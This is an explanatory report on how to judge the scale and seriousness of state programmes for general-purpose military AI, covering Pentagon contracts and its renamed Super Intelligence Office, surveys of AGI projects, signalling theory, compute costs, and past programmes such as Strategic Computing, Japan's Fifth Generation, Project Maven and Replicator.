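# State programmes for general-purpose military AI: how large and how serious they are

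## What counts as a state programme for general-purpose military AI

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can handle many kinds of task without being built for each one. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can draft a report, translate a message or write computer code. Narrow AI does one job, such as picking out vehicles in aerial images, and armed forces have used it for years. Governments now say they want general-purpose AI too, and since September 2026 the US government has used the word "superintelligence" for AI of any sort.

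It is hard to judge how serious such statements are without deciding what counts as a programme. A defence ministry may pay for chatbot accounts, retrain a chatbot on its own manuals, or train a new model from scratch. A ministry doing any of these can truthfully claim to be investing in general-purpose AI, but only one that trains a new model is trying to build it.

### The terms

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and nearly all of them come from private laboratories. The Pentagon (the US defence department, also officially called the Department of War since 2025) defines frontier AI by who makes it. An official quoted in Task & Purpose's *The Pentagon is throwing $200 million at ‘Grok for Government’* said the term refers to companies that "lead development of the most advanced AI models and technologies".

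Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ and no agreed test exists. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) defines it more loosely as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, even if it is not very sophisticated. Present-day language models arguably meet this looser definition, but whether they meet the stricter one is much more disputed. Superintelligence, in its technical sense, lies well beyond either. Fitzgerald and colleagues define it as AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence, and they mention the common proposal that it would develop from a "seed" system that keeps improving itself.

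None of these terms implies a weapon. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further orders once a person has activated it. A missile that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it meets this definition without containing a learned model. Narrow software may be enough for a drone swarm to navigate, avoid collisions and divide up targets. A language model that writes supply reports is general-purpose AI but not a weapon. General-purpose AI and autonomous weapons can be combined, for instance if a language model plans a swarm's mission.

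Budgets tend to merge autonomy and AI. An older assessment by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, found that less than a third of the Pentagon's money for autonomy research was related to AI. The request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for "autonomy and AI", mostly for uncrewed vehicles and their software. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, $200 million of that, about 1.5 per cent, was specifically for AI and automation. The $13.4 billion total therefore greatly overstates spending on general-purpose AI.

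### Buying, adapting and developing

Buying means using a commercial model as its maker supplies it. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees access to commercial language models. Adnkronos' *Usa, il Dipartimento della Guerra porta Gemini di Google in trincea* reports that the first frontier model on the platform was Gemini for Government, which Google built. The platform is certified for sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon offers its staff free training.

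Adapting a model means retraining or otherwise modifying it for military use. The Pentagon's 2025 awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI roughly fit this category, since they pay for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself, for purposes that include warfighting and intelligence. The announcement gave almost no detail, as Task & Purpose complained at the time, so the companies may be retraining their models or only writing software around them. If they are only writing software, the awards are closer to buying.

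Developing means training a frontier model under state direction. A clear military example is hard to find. The nearest one in the survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues is DSO-CA, a project at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency. The laboratory worked on its own general system, but at nowhere near the scale of a frontier model. The project appears to have lapsed by 2020, after its leader left.

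Only developing general AI counts as "aiming at" it in the strict sense. A useful test is whether the work would lose its goal if the defence ministry withdrew. Google would have trained Gemini for its other customers without GenAI.mil, so the Pentagon's purchase did not set the goal. A ministry that adapts a model has more say over how it behaves, but somebody else chose to create the model's general abilities and paid for them. Public funding is not enough to pass the test either. US military agencies have funded university research on AGI for years, often as basic science with no clear military application, but the academics chose the direction.

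Buying and adapting models still matters. An army that plans operations with a purchased model is using general-purpose AI, with whatever advantages and errors the model brings, and who trained it makes little difference to the army's opponents. Purchases also leave a state with secure computers, staff with security clearances and usable military data, all of which a development programme would need later. A rival government may be unable to tell a big customer from a developer at an early stage, especially when the customer describes its purchases in the terms a developer would use.

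### The Super Intelligence Office

On 13 November 2026, the Pentagon renamed its central AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office, which dates from late 2021, was previously called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

The new name comes from a presidential order, not a technical development. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as replacing the term "artificial intelligence". Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, reports, websites and policy documents. Trump's stated reason, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*, was that "artificial" makes the technology sound unreal.

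The rebrand changed the office's logo, web address and social media accounts, and the new name was due to spread through the department's digital systems over the following weeks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports the department's assurance that existing programmes, open solicitations and partnerships with companies would continue. UA.News, citing the trade outlet Breaking Defense, adds that the mission is the same. The office also keeps its portfolio of GenAI.mil, the Maven Smart System (which searches satellite and drone imagery for targets) and the War Data Platform, a central data hub. In July the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on that hub, including a service desk.

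Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, said "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes" and described the mission as harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" for "decisive military superiority across every domain". Under the order's own definition, he was talking about software that the Pentagon already runs, though a reader who knows the technical meaning of "superintelligence" will think he was announcing a programme for machines far beyond human ability. The definition clause, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, makes "super intelligence" cover exactly the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence. The statute, in the wording given by Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine that works towards goals set by people and produces predictions, advice or decisions that affect a physical or simulated setting, which would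 include a program that forecasts demand for spare parts.

The armed services read the order the same way. The Marine Corps told its personnel in October that "SI" covers the same technologies as before and that the rules on security, privacy, acquisition and responsible use do not change with the name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The Navy has asked for "Super Intelligence" concepts to help it lay out the systems inside a new attack submarine.

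Superintelligence in the technical sense does not exist, as UA.News points out, and *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the government's term more aspirational than accurate. Officials who use the term may not even be expressing an aspiration, because they have to use it. Trump wrote on 8 October that the White House regards anyone who sticks to the old term as "THE ENEMY", according to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). An American official who speaks of superintelligence after September 2026 is therefore complying with an order, and the word alone is not evidence of a plan to build anything.

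The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence", which may be wider or narrower than the present one. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can change the statute.

### Two counts of AGI projects

Since labels are a poor guide, the obvious alternative is to look for the projects themselves. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, did this in 2017 and 2020. Both surveys are now out of date, but their findings about militaries and their methods are still useful.

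*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 active projects across 30 countries, few of which had military connections. Baum worked entirely from open publications. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the survey lists its sources as 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists, web searches and Baum's prior knowledge.

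The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 projects across 37 countries. Most of the increase since the first survey, in 2017, came from better searching. The second survey added Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers. When Fitzgerald and colleagues used the wider search results to recount 2017, they found 70 projects, 25 of which the first survey had missed. The field had therefore grown by about two projects in three years. The count also gives equal weight to projects of very different sizes, the largest of which had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the previous three years, so a hobbyist's code repository and Google's DeepMind each count as one.

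Nine of the 72 projects had an identifiable military connection. A project was coded "yes" if it was part of a military organisation, took military money or worked with a military in any other way, even on something unrelated to AGI. It was coded "no" only if it stated that it did not work with militaries. The two that did so were AERA in Iceland, which openly rejects such ties, and the Human Brain Project, whose European Union funding restricted it to civil purposes. The other 61 were coded "unspecified". Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that many of these probably had no military ties, but could not confirm it. Nine is therefore a minimum for military contact of any sort, and it is weak evidence of how many militaries wanted AGI.

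The nine cases themselves are more informative than the share:

- Six were projects at US universities, mostly with basic-research money from bodies such as the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One of the six, Soar at the University of Michigan, also had a spin-off company that advertised military applications.
- Cyc, a Texas company's project dating from 1984, had worked for US defence agencies on subjects such as terrorism analysis.
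- The China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, both under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had collaborated with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. They were also the only two projects of the 72 that sat wholly inside a government.

Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded from the public record that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. Their survey excluded secret programmes, so it cannot rule them out.

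Both totals are lower bounds because a search of open publications, conducted mainly in English, will miss projects that publish little or publish in other languages. Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence at the time, and Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred that about six more might be hidden in 2020.

The 2020 survey's largest deliberate omission was projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large layered networks on data, unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to survey individually, and researchers disagreed about whether deep learning could ever lead to general intelligence. Deep learning later produced the language models that people now mean by general-purpose AI.

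The list of leading builders has changed since 2020, when the four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-research efforts in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The four companies that the Pentagon called "frontier AI" in 2025 were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and neither Anthropic nor xAI appears among the survey's 72 projects. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind was among the nine projects with a known military connection in 2020. Because the survey counts any military funding as a connection, OpenAI would now qualify through its Pentagon award, and DeepMind probably would through Google's. Military links were once found mostly in small university groups and are now common among the companies that build the most capable models. Fitzgerald and colleagues had expected governments to act mainly as regulators of private AGI research and not as its drivers. The Pentagon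 has since become a customer, a role that their forecast did not mention and that still falls short of directing what the companies train.

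## How to tell a serious programme from an announcement

A government that wants general-purpose AI for its armed forces states an aim, writes a strategy with named tasks, requests a budget, gets the money enacted, signs contracts, installs computing power, hires staff and tests the resulting system. Governments do not always follow that order. An army can, for example, open chatbot accounts before anyone has written a strategy. But the later stages generally cost more and are harder to reverse. Every stage produces some evidence that outsiders can see, though that evidence can mislead them.

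### From speech to contract

Speeches, orders and press releases are the easiest evidence to find and take almost no effort to produce. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the term "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing the thing it stands for, and few signals are easier to fake than a stated aim. A signal's meaning can also change when people have perverse incentives to send it. The compulsory use of "super intelligence" in American documents is an extreme case of this.

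A strategy is better evidence of a serious programme if it names a task, a responsible office, a deadline and a source of money, because others can then see whether that office fails. It can still mislead if it presents work already under way as new, or sets deadlines long after its signatories will have left office.

In the United States, the president's budget request comes next. The published documents break the total into lines, so an outsider can check what is in it. But the request itself provides no money, and Congress can refuse it, even when it is as large as the $46 billion the administration wants for military AI. A ministry can also inflate the AI figure in its request by moving existing drone projects under an AI heading, without starting any new work. The Pentagon's request for "autonomy and AI" uses a broad heading, and little of the money is specifically for AI.

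Officials can also quote a total for several years as if it were annual. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a comparison written for Congress, shows how multi-year totals can mislead. In 2008 dollars, American research on energy technology cost $118 billion, more than the Apollo moon landings ($98 billion) and over five times as much as the atomic bomb project ($22 billion). But the energy spending covered 35 years and averaged about $3 billion a year, against $7 billion for Apollo and $4 billion for the bomb.

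Congress permits a programme through an authorisation and funds it through a separate appropriation, so a politician can truthfully announce an authorised sum that the programme never receives. Published laws also leave out the details of classified budget lines, so a public budget gives only a minimum for what a state spends. The classic example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Officials first estimated its cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it eventually cost $2.2 billion. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who asked about it. In February 1944, as Stine recounts, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while remaining "completely in the dark" about the project.

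The Pentagon obligates money when it commits itself by contract, and it announces many of its larger contracts. A common mistake is to treat a contract's ceiling as the amount committed. The "up to $200 million" in each of the Pentagon's 2025 awards to AI companies is the most it could spend and may be far more than it does spend. China publishes much less about its defence budget, so tenders are some of the best evidence available. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and describes them as a "wish list". A tender shows that a military unit wants something specific enough to describe to a supplier, but not that a supplier delivered it.

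### Chips, staff and tests

Large amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, are hard to hide. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a national project on the scale of the moon programme could gather the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Running them would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. Anyone looking for such a site could find its power lines. A project that spread its training over several places would be harder to spot, and a ministry that rents time in a commercial data centre may leave no physical trace of its own.

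A programme can also announce capacity before its machines are running. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the supply of AI chips is constrained, so a ministry that has the money may still have to wait. Even Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion in October 2026 because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Charles Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly count of technology companies' capital spending.

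Job advertisements, organisation charts and published papers give some idea of a programme's staff. Headcounts are less reliable, because a ministry can include contractors, or everyone who has finished a short course on using chatbots. If a state wants to develop a model, the number of staff who have trained a large one before matters more than the total. Berg and Ho note that scaling up requires preliminary experiments and smaller trial runs, which take time however much money is available. They suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected.

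Tested capability is the best evidence if the tests are independent, the tasks resemble military work and someone publishes the failures. A demonstration staged by the supplier usually meets none of these conditions. High scores on public benchmarks can also mislead, because exam-style tests are a poor guide to how a model handles forged reports or a jammed radio link. Armed forces have good reasons to keep real results secret, so a lack of published results is weak evidence of failure.

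### Costly signals

Some of this evidence deserves more trust because it is what political scientists call a costly signal, an action that a state without the stated intention would be unlikely to take because it is expensive or hard to reverse. Suppose that being believed is worth $2 billion to a government that means to build a system and $500 million to one that is bluffing. A rival learns nothing from a $10 million publicity campaign, because either government would pay for it. Spending $1 billion does distinguish them, because only the serious government would gain by it. More generally, a signal of cost *c* is informative when *V*(bluffing) < *c* < *V*(serious), where *V* is what each sort of government gains from being believed.

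Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to incur such costs. They can tie their hands by making a public threat or promise that their own citizens will punish them for abandoning, or sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but may later recover. He found in experiments that all four kinds improve credibility when the costs are high, and that reducible costs can do so even when they are low.

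Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, the Georgetown centre that also assessed the Pentagon's autonomy budget. Most of their examples are ways for a government or company to show that it is being careful with AI. The same logic works for showing ambition, so each of their examples below has a counterpart from a military programme:

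- **Tied hands.** A government publicly commits itself to testing its AI models. The counterpart is a president who promises a working system by a certain date. A promise of "superiority" ties nobody's hands, since no one can say when the government has broken it.
- **Sunk costs.** A government builds large facilities for testing AI. For a military programme, a completed training run would count, since the electricity and chip time are gone whatever happens next.
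- **Instalment costs.** A government undertakes to keep account of how data centres use their AI chips, and has to go on paying for the monitoring. A military laboratory's salaries and power bills work the same way, and a government can stop paying them.
- **Reducible costs.** A developer invests in models whose workings people can inspect, which may pay for itself later if the models prove more useful. A classified data centre is similar, because the ministry recovers its cost only by putting it to work.

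These ideas are most useful for judging a government that wants to be believed. A government building in secret will avoid sending signals, as the United States did in 1943, so a lack of signals proves little. An expensive action may also have a motive unrelated to AI, such as creating jobs in a particular district. CSET adds that some signals are unintentional, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments. A foreign intelligence service could easily mistake a data centre that Google built for its advertisers for part of an American military plan.

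### How large is large?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual comparisons for a large state effort. The costs and budget shares below come from Stine, and the workforce figures come from the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* and from *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, part of a NASA history.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion (1942–46) | $19.4 billion (1960–73) |
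| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Same share of GDP in late 2026 | about $132 billion a year | about $132 billion a year |
| Workforce | over 500,000 people across five years | 376,700 contractor employees in 1965, plus NASA's own staff |

US GDP was running at $33.0 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to JEC Republicans' *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026), so 0.4% of GDP is $132 billion in present-day money. The revised growth figure in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) is slightly higher, but the rounded result is the same.

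Berg and Ho give a peak of 0.8 per cent for the Apollo years, which would be $264 billion a year today. Their figure covers all of NASA, including work unrelated to the moon. Apollo's total cost also depends on what one includes. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reaches $25.8 billion by adding indirect costs, and The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole crewed lunar effort at $338 billion in recent dollars. The size of the Manhattan Project's workforce is similarly ambiguous. The usual figure of about 125,000 is the number who worked on it at its peak, but many workers came and went.

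Training a frontier model costs much less than either project did at its peak. When Berg and Ho wrote in July 2025, the model trained with the most compute was xAI's Grok 3, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁶ operations. They put the H100's performance at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price, assumed that a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, and doubled the result because lower-precision arithmetic is faster. At those rates, a dollar's worth of chips performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations in 100 days, so a 100-day run the size of Grok 3's needs about $2.6 billion of chips, or 2 per cent of what a Manhattan-sized project would spend in a year. If the chips last four years, as Berg and Ho assume elsewhere, the run uses up about $180 million of their value.

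Those sums leave out electricity, buildings, failed experiments and, above all, staff. They are also out of date. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the training run for a late-2026 flagship model may well need several times as much hardware. A laboratory also needs compute to serve customers and do research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025. A state could train one large model for a few billion dollars, but keeping up with these companies year after year would be far more expensive.

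Technology companies' own investment is larger than any of the government projects. In January, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported plans to spend at least $640 billion on data centres, equipment and other capital goods in 2026. By July their plans had risen to between $720 billion and $745 billion, and in October the top of that range fell to $740 billion, by Charles Fitzgerald's count. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) in June put the largest American technology companies' spending for the year at $670 billion, about 2 per cent of GDP. The October plans come to 2.2 per cent of GDP, between five and six times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

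These are mostly real purchases by now. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that most of the third quarter's spending went on chips and server sites. The total still overstates AI investment because it also includes, for example, ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses.

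### Does the money matter if companies have already paid?

The main objection to measuring programmes by their budgets is that private companies have already paid to develop the models. In 1942 the US government had to pay for every step of developing the atomic bomb because no company sold one. As Stine points out, the government was also the customer for both the bomb and the moon rocket. The customers for general-purpose AI are mostly private. A defence ministry can use a model that cost billions to develop for the price of a subscription, so its AI budget may be small simply because access costs so little.

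The objection is right about buying AI, because an army's spending on chatbot accounts is a very poor measure of how capable the chatbots are or how much its officers rely on them.

Spending is only a partial guide to whether a ministry is adapting existing models. The companies' investment does not pay for classified computers, cleared staff, military data or tests under battlefield conditions, so a ministry that spends nothing on these is unlikely to be doing much adapting. But the sums can be modest. The Pentagon's four awards of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million. That would buy less than a third of the chips needed for a training run the size of Grok 3's, but might in principle rent all of them for 100 days, so the amount alone does not show whether the Pentagon is adapting models or developing one. The awards' stated purpose, to build "agentic AI workflows", is better evidence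 that it is not training a frontier model.

The objection is weakest when a state develops its own model. Private companies choose their own goals, so a state that wants a frontier model built to its own design has to pay for it or take over somebody else's computers. Berg and Ho's imagined national project relies on consolidating private resources, which could give a government far more compute than its budget would suggest. But a takeover on that scale would be hard to hide, because the companies' customers would notice the missing capacity. Budgets also don't show whether a programme has a clear goal. Stine found that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a single, concrete goal, whereas energy research had several that sometimes conflicted. There is no agreed test for "artificial general intelligence", so a programme could spend heavily on it without anyone being able to tell whether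 it had succeeded.

The objection also depends on the companies being willing to keep paying. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, was minus $42.4 billion over the past year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a November survey in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. If private investment falls, states that want the most capable models will have to find more of the money themselves, and their budgets will be a better guide to their intentions.

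## What earlier state programmes for machine intelligence delivered

In the 1980s no company sold anything like general-purpose AI, so a government that wanted it had to pay for the research. The United States and Japan both funded programmes, and neither got the machine intelligence it had hoped for. Two later Pentagon programmes had much narrower goals. Project Maven began in 2017 to search drone video, and the Replicator initiative began in 2023 to field thousands of cheap drones. There is enough public information on all four programmes for outsiders to compare what was promised with what was delivered.

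### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

The Strategic Computing Initiative was DARPA's attempt to build machine intelligence in about ten years. The machines were meant to run ten billion instructions a second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human" (Roland and Shiman 2002, *Strategic Computing*, a history of the programme). DARPA commissioned that history, withdrew its support before the historians had finished, and never gave them full access to its files. They got many of their best documents from former employees' attics and garages. The book is therefore independent of the agency, though parts of it rest on interviews and memory.

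Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, pictured Strategic Computing as a pyramid. Better chips would allow faster computers, faster computers would run AI software, and the software would produce machine intelligence. He wanted much of the software to be generic, so that any armed service could apply the same speech or vision program to its own problem. This aim makes the programme a close precedent for the present interest in general-purpose AI.

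DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for a pyramid. He wanted products and dates, whereas Kahn thought nobody could say in advance what the research would yield. The plan of October 1983 included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, with one application for each service:

- The army would get a vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back.
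- The air force would get a "pilot's associate", a program to monitor an aircraft's systems and advise on tactics.
- The navy would get a battle management system to assess threats and draft plans for a fleet.

According to DARPA's accounts, the agency spent just over $1 billion in total, on top of its normal computing budget. Before adjusting for inflation, that was roughly half the cost of the Manhattan Project four decades earlier. The vehicle's vision system alone needed 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while computers of the time could run 30 to 40 million.

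Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the vehicle. In May 1985 it covered 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, slower than a person walks, and steered by vision for 870 of them. DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had gone before. But shadows, dirt on the road and the low autumn sun glinting off pebbles in the tarmac confused the vision system. The engineers found they needed different road-finding programs for flat ground, hills and curves. Preparing for frequent public demonstrations also left them little time to test riskier ideas from the universities. DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon University kept a series of cheaper test vehicles going, but by 2002 none of them could do what the 1983 plan had promised.

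The pilot's associate produced some useful components before it too ended early. The navy did better, getting two working systems for planning and analysis, although the plan for its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor had listed five. Developers set up a test room at the headquarters and fed it the same data that the real command centre received. The navy wrote the requirements, and experienced officers tried each version and said what was wrong with it. Programs for speech recognition and for understanding ordinary English met or beat their targets. Roland and Shiman also repeat a claim that DART, a logistics program, was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI.

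The general part of the programme was the least successful. Expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, worked for particular planning jobs, but nobody built one that worked for all of them. Researchers also failed to find a vision program that could reliably interpret camera images. Roland and Shiman contrast the programme with Apollo, whose managers could schedule the work because the parts already existed or were within reach, whereas Strategic Computing's managers had to schedule work that depended on things not yet invented.

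They also kept changing the schedule. The historians count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who oversaw the writing of the 1983 plan, all left within months of each other in 1985, and budget cuts followed. But better management might not have been enough. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computer, warned in a 1984 Defense Science Board report that the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the do-able". By the late 1980s DARPA was moving the money towards faster computers for scientific calculation. It never announced that it had given up on machine intelligence, and the programme ended almost unnoticed in June 1993.

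### The Fifth Generation, 1982–1992

Japan's Fifth Generation project was a civilian programme, run by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry through a new research institute, ICOT, with the country's computer manufacturers. Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, describe its two combined goals as software that could reason with stored knowledge and computers with many processors working in parallel to run that software fast enough. Shapiro (1992), looking back at a report he had written ten years earlier, recalled that the project was also meant to raise Japan's prestige and answer the accusation that Japan only exploited other countries' ideas.

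The Fifth Generation Computer Project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The engineers built parallel computers designed for logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine works out what follows from them. They chose the language Prolog, while American AI researchers mostly used LISP, according to San José State University's account of the project.

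Far fewer people used these machines than the publicity had suggested. Haridi and Sundström point out that most of the software ran only on the project's own hardware, so researchers elsewhere could not try it or report its faults. ICOT lent out some of its computers, but this had little effect. According to Hwang's Korean assessment, *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過* (1992), the Japanese government announced in June 1992 that it would publish all the results. By then the project's ten years were over and the founding committee for a successor project had already met. Roland and Shiman credit the Fifth Generation with strengthening Japan's computing industry, but note that the American lead in AI and software grew over the same decade.

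### Did fear of Japan pay for the American programme?

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take over AI, and Congress took the warning seriously. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that the Pentagon seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper was asking for $50 million to start Strategic Computing, and Battista recommended substantially more. Cooper later admitted that he and his colleagues had "trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and that he had visited Japan to gather material for the argument.

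He did not believe it himself. Cooper, Kahn and others who visited the Fifth Generation project came back convinced that the Japanese were well behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Kahn wanted the money because he thought American computer science had been underfunded since the mid-1970s and was ready for large advances. He took the idea to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its project, so the Japanese announcement probably did not inspire it. Kahn's first written proposal, in September 1982, did use competition with Japan to justify the amount, but the next version, in May 1983, replaced Japan with the Soviet Union.

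The claim that fear of Japan funded the American military programme is therefore about half right. The fear helped to win over Congress, which approved the programme that December, but it does not explain why Kahn proposed the programme, and President Reagan was increasing defence spending anyway. Roland and Shiman list Japan as one of four causes, along with Kahn's technical optimism, Reagan's build-up and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper, and they decline to guess what would have happened without any one of them. At least some of the fear was sincere. Cooper's superior, Richard DeLauer, and the head of MIT's computer science laboratory were both seriously worried about Japan, though the American officials who had looked at the Fifth Generation most closely were among the least alarmed. The Fifth Generation was a civilian project and never overtook its rivals, but according to Hwang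 it also helped to prompt Britain's Alvey programme and MCC, an American research consortium of private companies.

### Project Maven, from 2017

Project Maven began on 26 April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, signed a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wrote that the Pentagon had to adopt AI much faster, but he gave the project a small first task, which was to provide software to help analysts search drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. The analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the project, said that hiring another 1,000 of them was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

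The memo created a project office under the Pentagon's intelligence chief and required monthly reports to Work. It also required the team to fit its software into existing military systems in "90-day sprints", but set no budget. The team started with six people, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and concentrated on 38 classes of objects, as the Department of Defense reported at the time.

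The software was soon in use against Islamic State. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called this a "frankly incredible success" and reported strong praise from the analysts, though praise is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. Maven's survival is more persuasive than the praise. Work left office within months, but the project continued. It also survived the discovery of Google's part in it, within a year of the memo (C4ISRNET, 2018), and the protest this set off among Google's staff. Contractors such as Palantir and Amazon later joined the project. The Pentagon says Maven helped to find targets for American air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. The Maven Smart System is now one of the main products of the Super Intelligence Office.

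Maven's first job was to recognise objects in images, a task similar to the one the autonomous vehicle had failed at in the 1980s. By 2017 technology companies had largely worked out how to do this. According to C4ISRNET, Work wanted the Pentagon to share in advances that the technology industry already benefited from. The team still had to label military footage, find computing power and connect the results to old systems.

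### Replicator, 2023–2025

Replicator's goal was the easiest of the four to check. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose (Brookings, 2025). The Pentagon allocated about $500 million to the initiative in fiscal year 2024, according to The Washington Times (2024). A single drone needs only narrow software. Coordinating hundreds or thousands of drones, even under jamming, was the harder technical aim, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command said the Pentagon was acquiring software to do this.

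By the August 2025 deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems, several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025). Responsible Statecraft cites the Congressional Research Service for the same finding. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), so outsiders cannot say how large the shortfall was.

Officials had described the programme more favourably. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides towards" fielding thousands, but that phrase could describe almost any number. T.S. Allen, who had directed Replicator's first phase, said that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line when he left. He called that "mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025). The contracts count in the programme's favour because they committed real money, but Hicks had promised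 drones in the field. Other supporters told The Washington Times that Replicator's more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys equipment, though nobody had quantified that goal.

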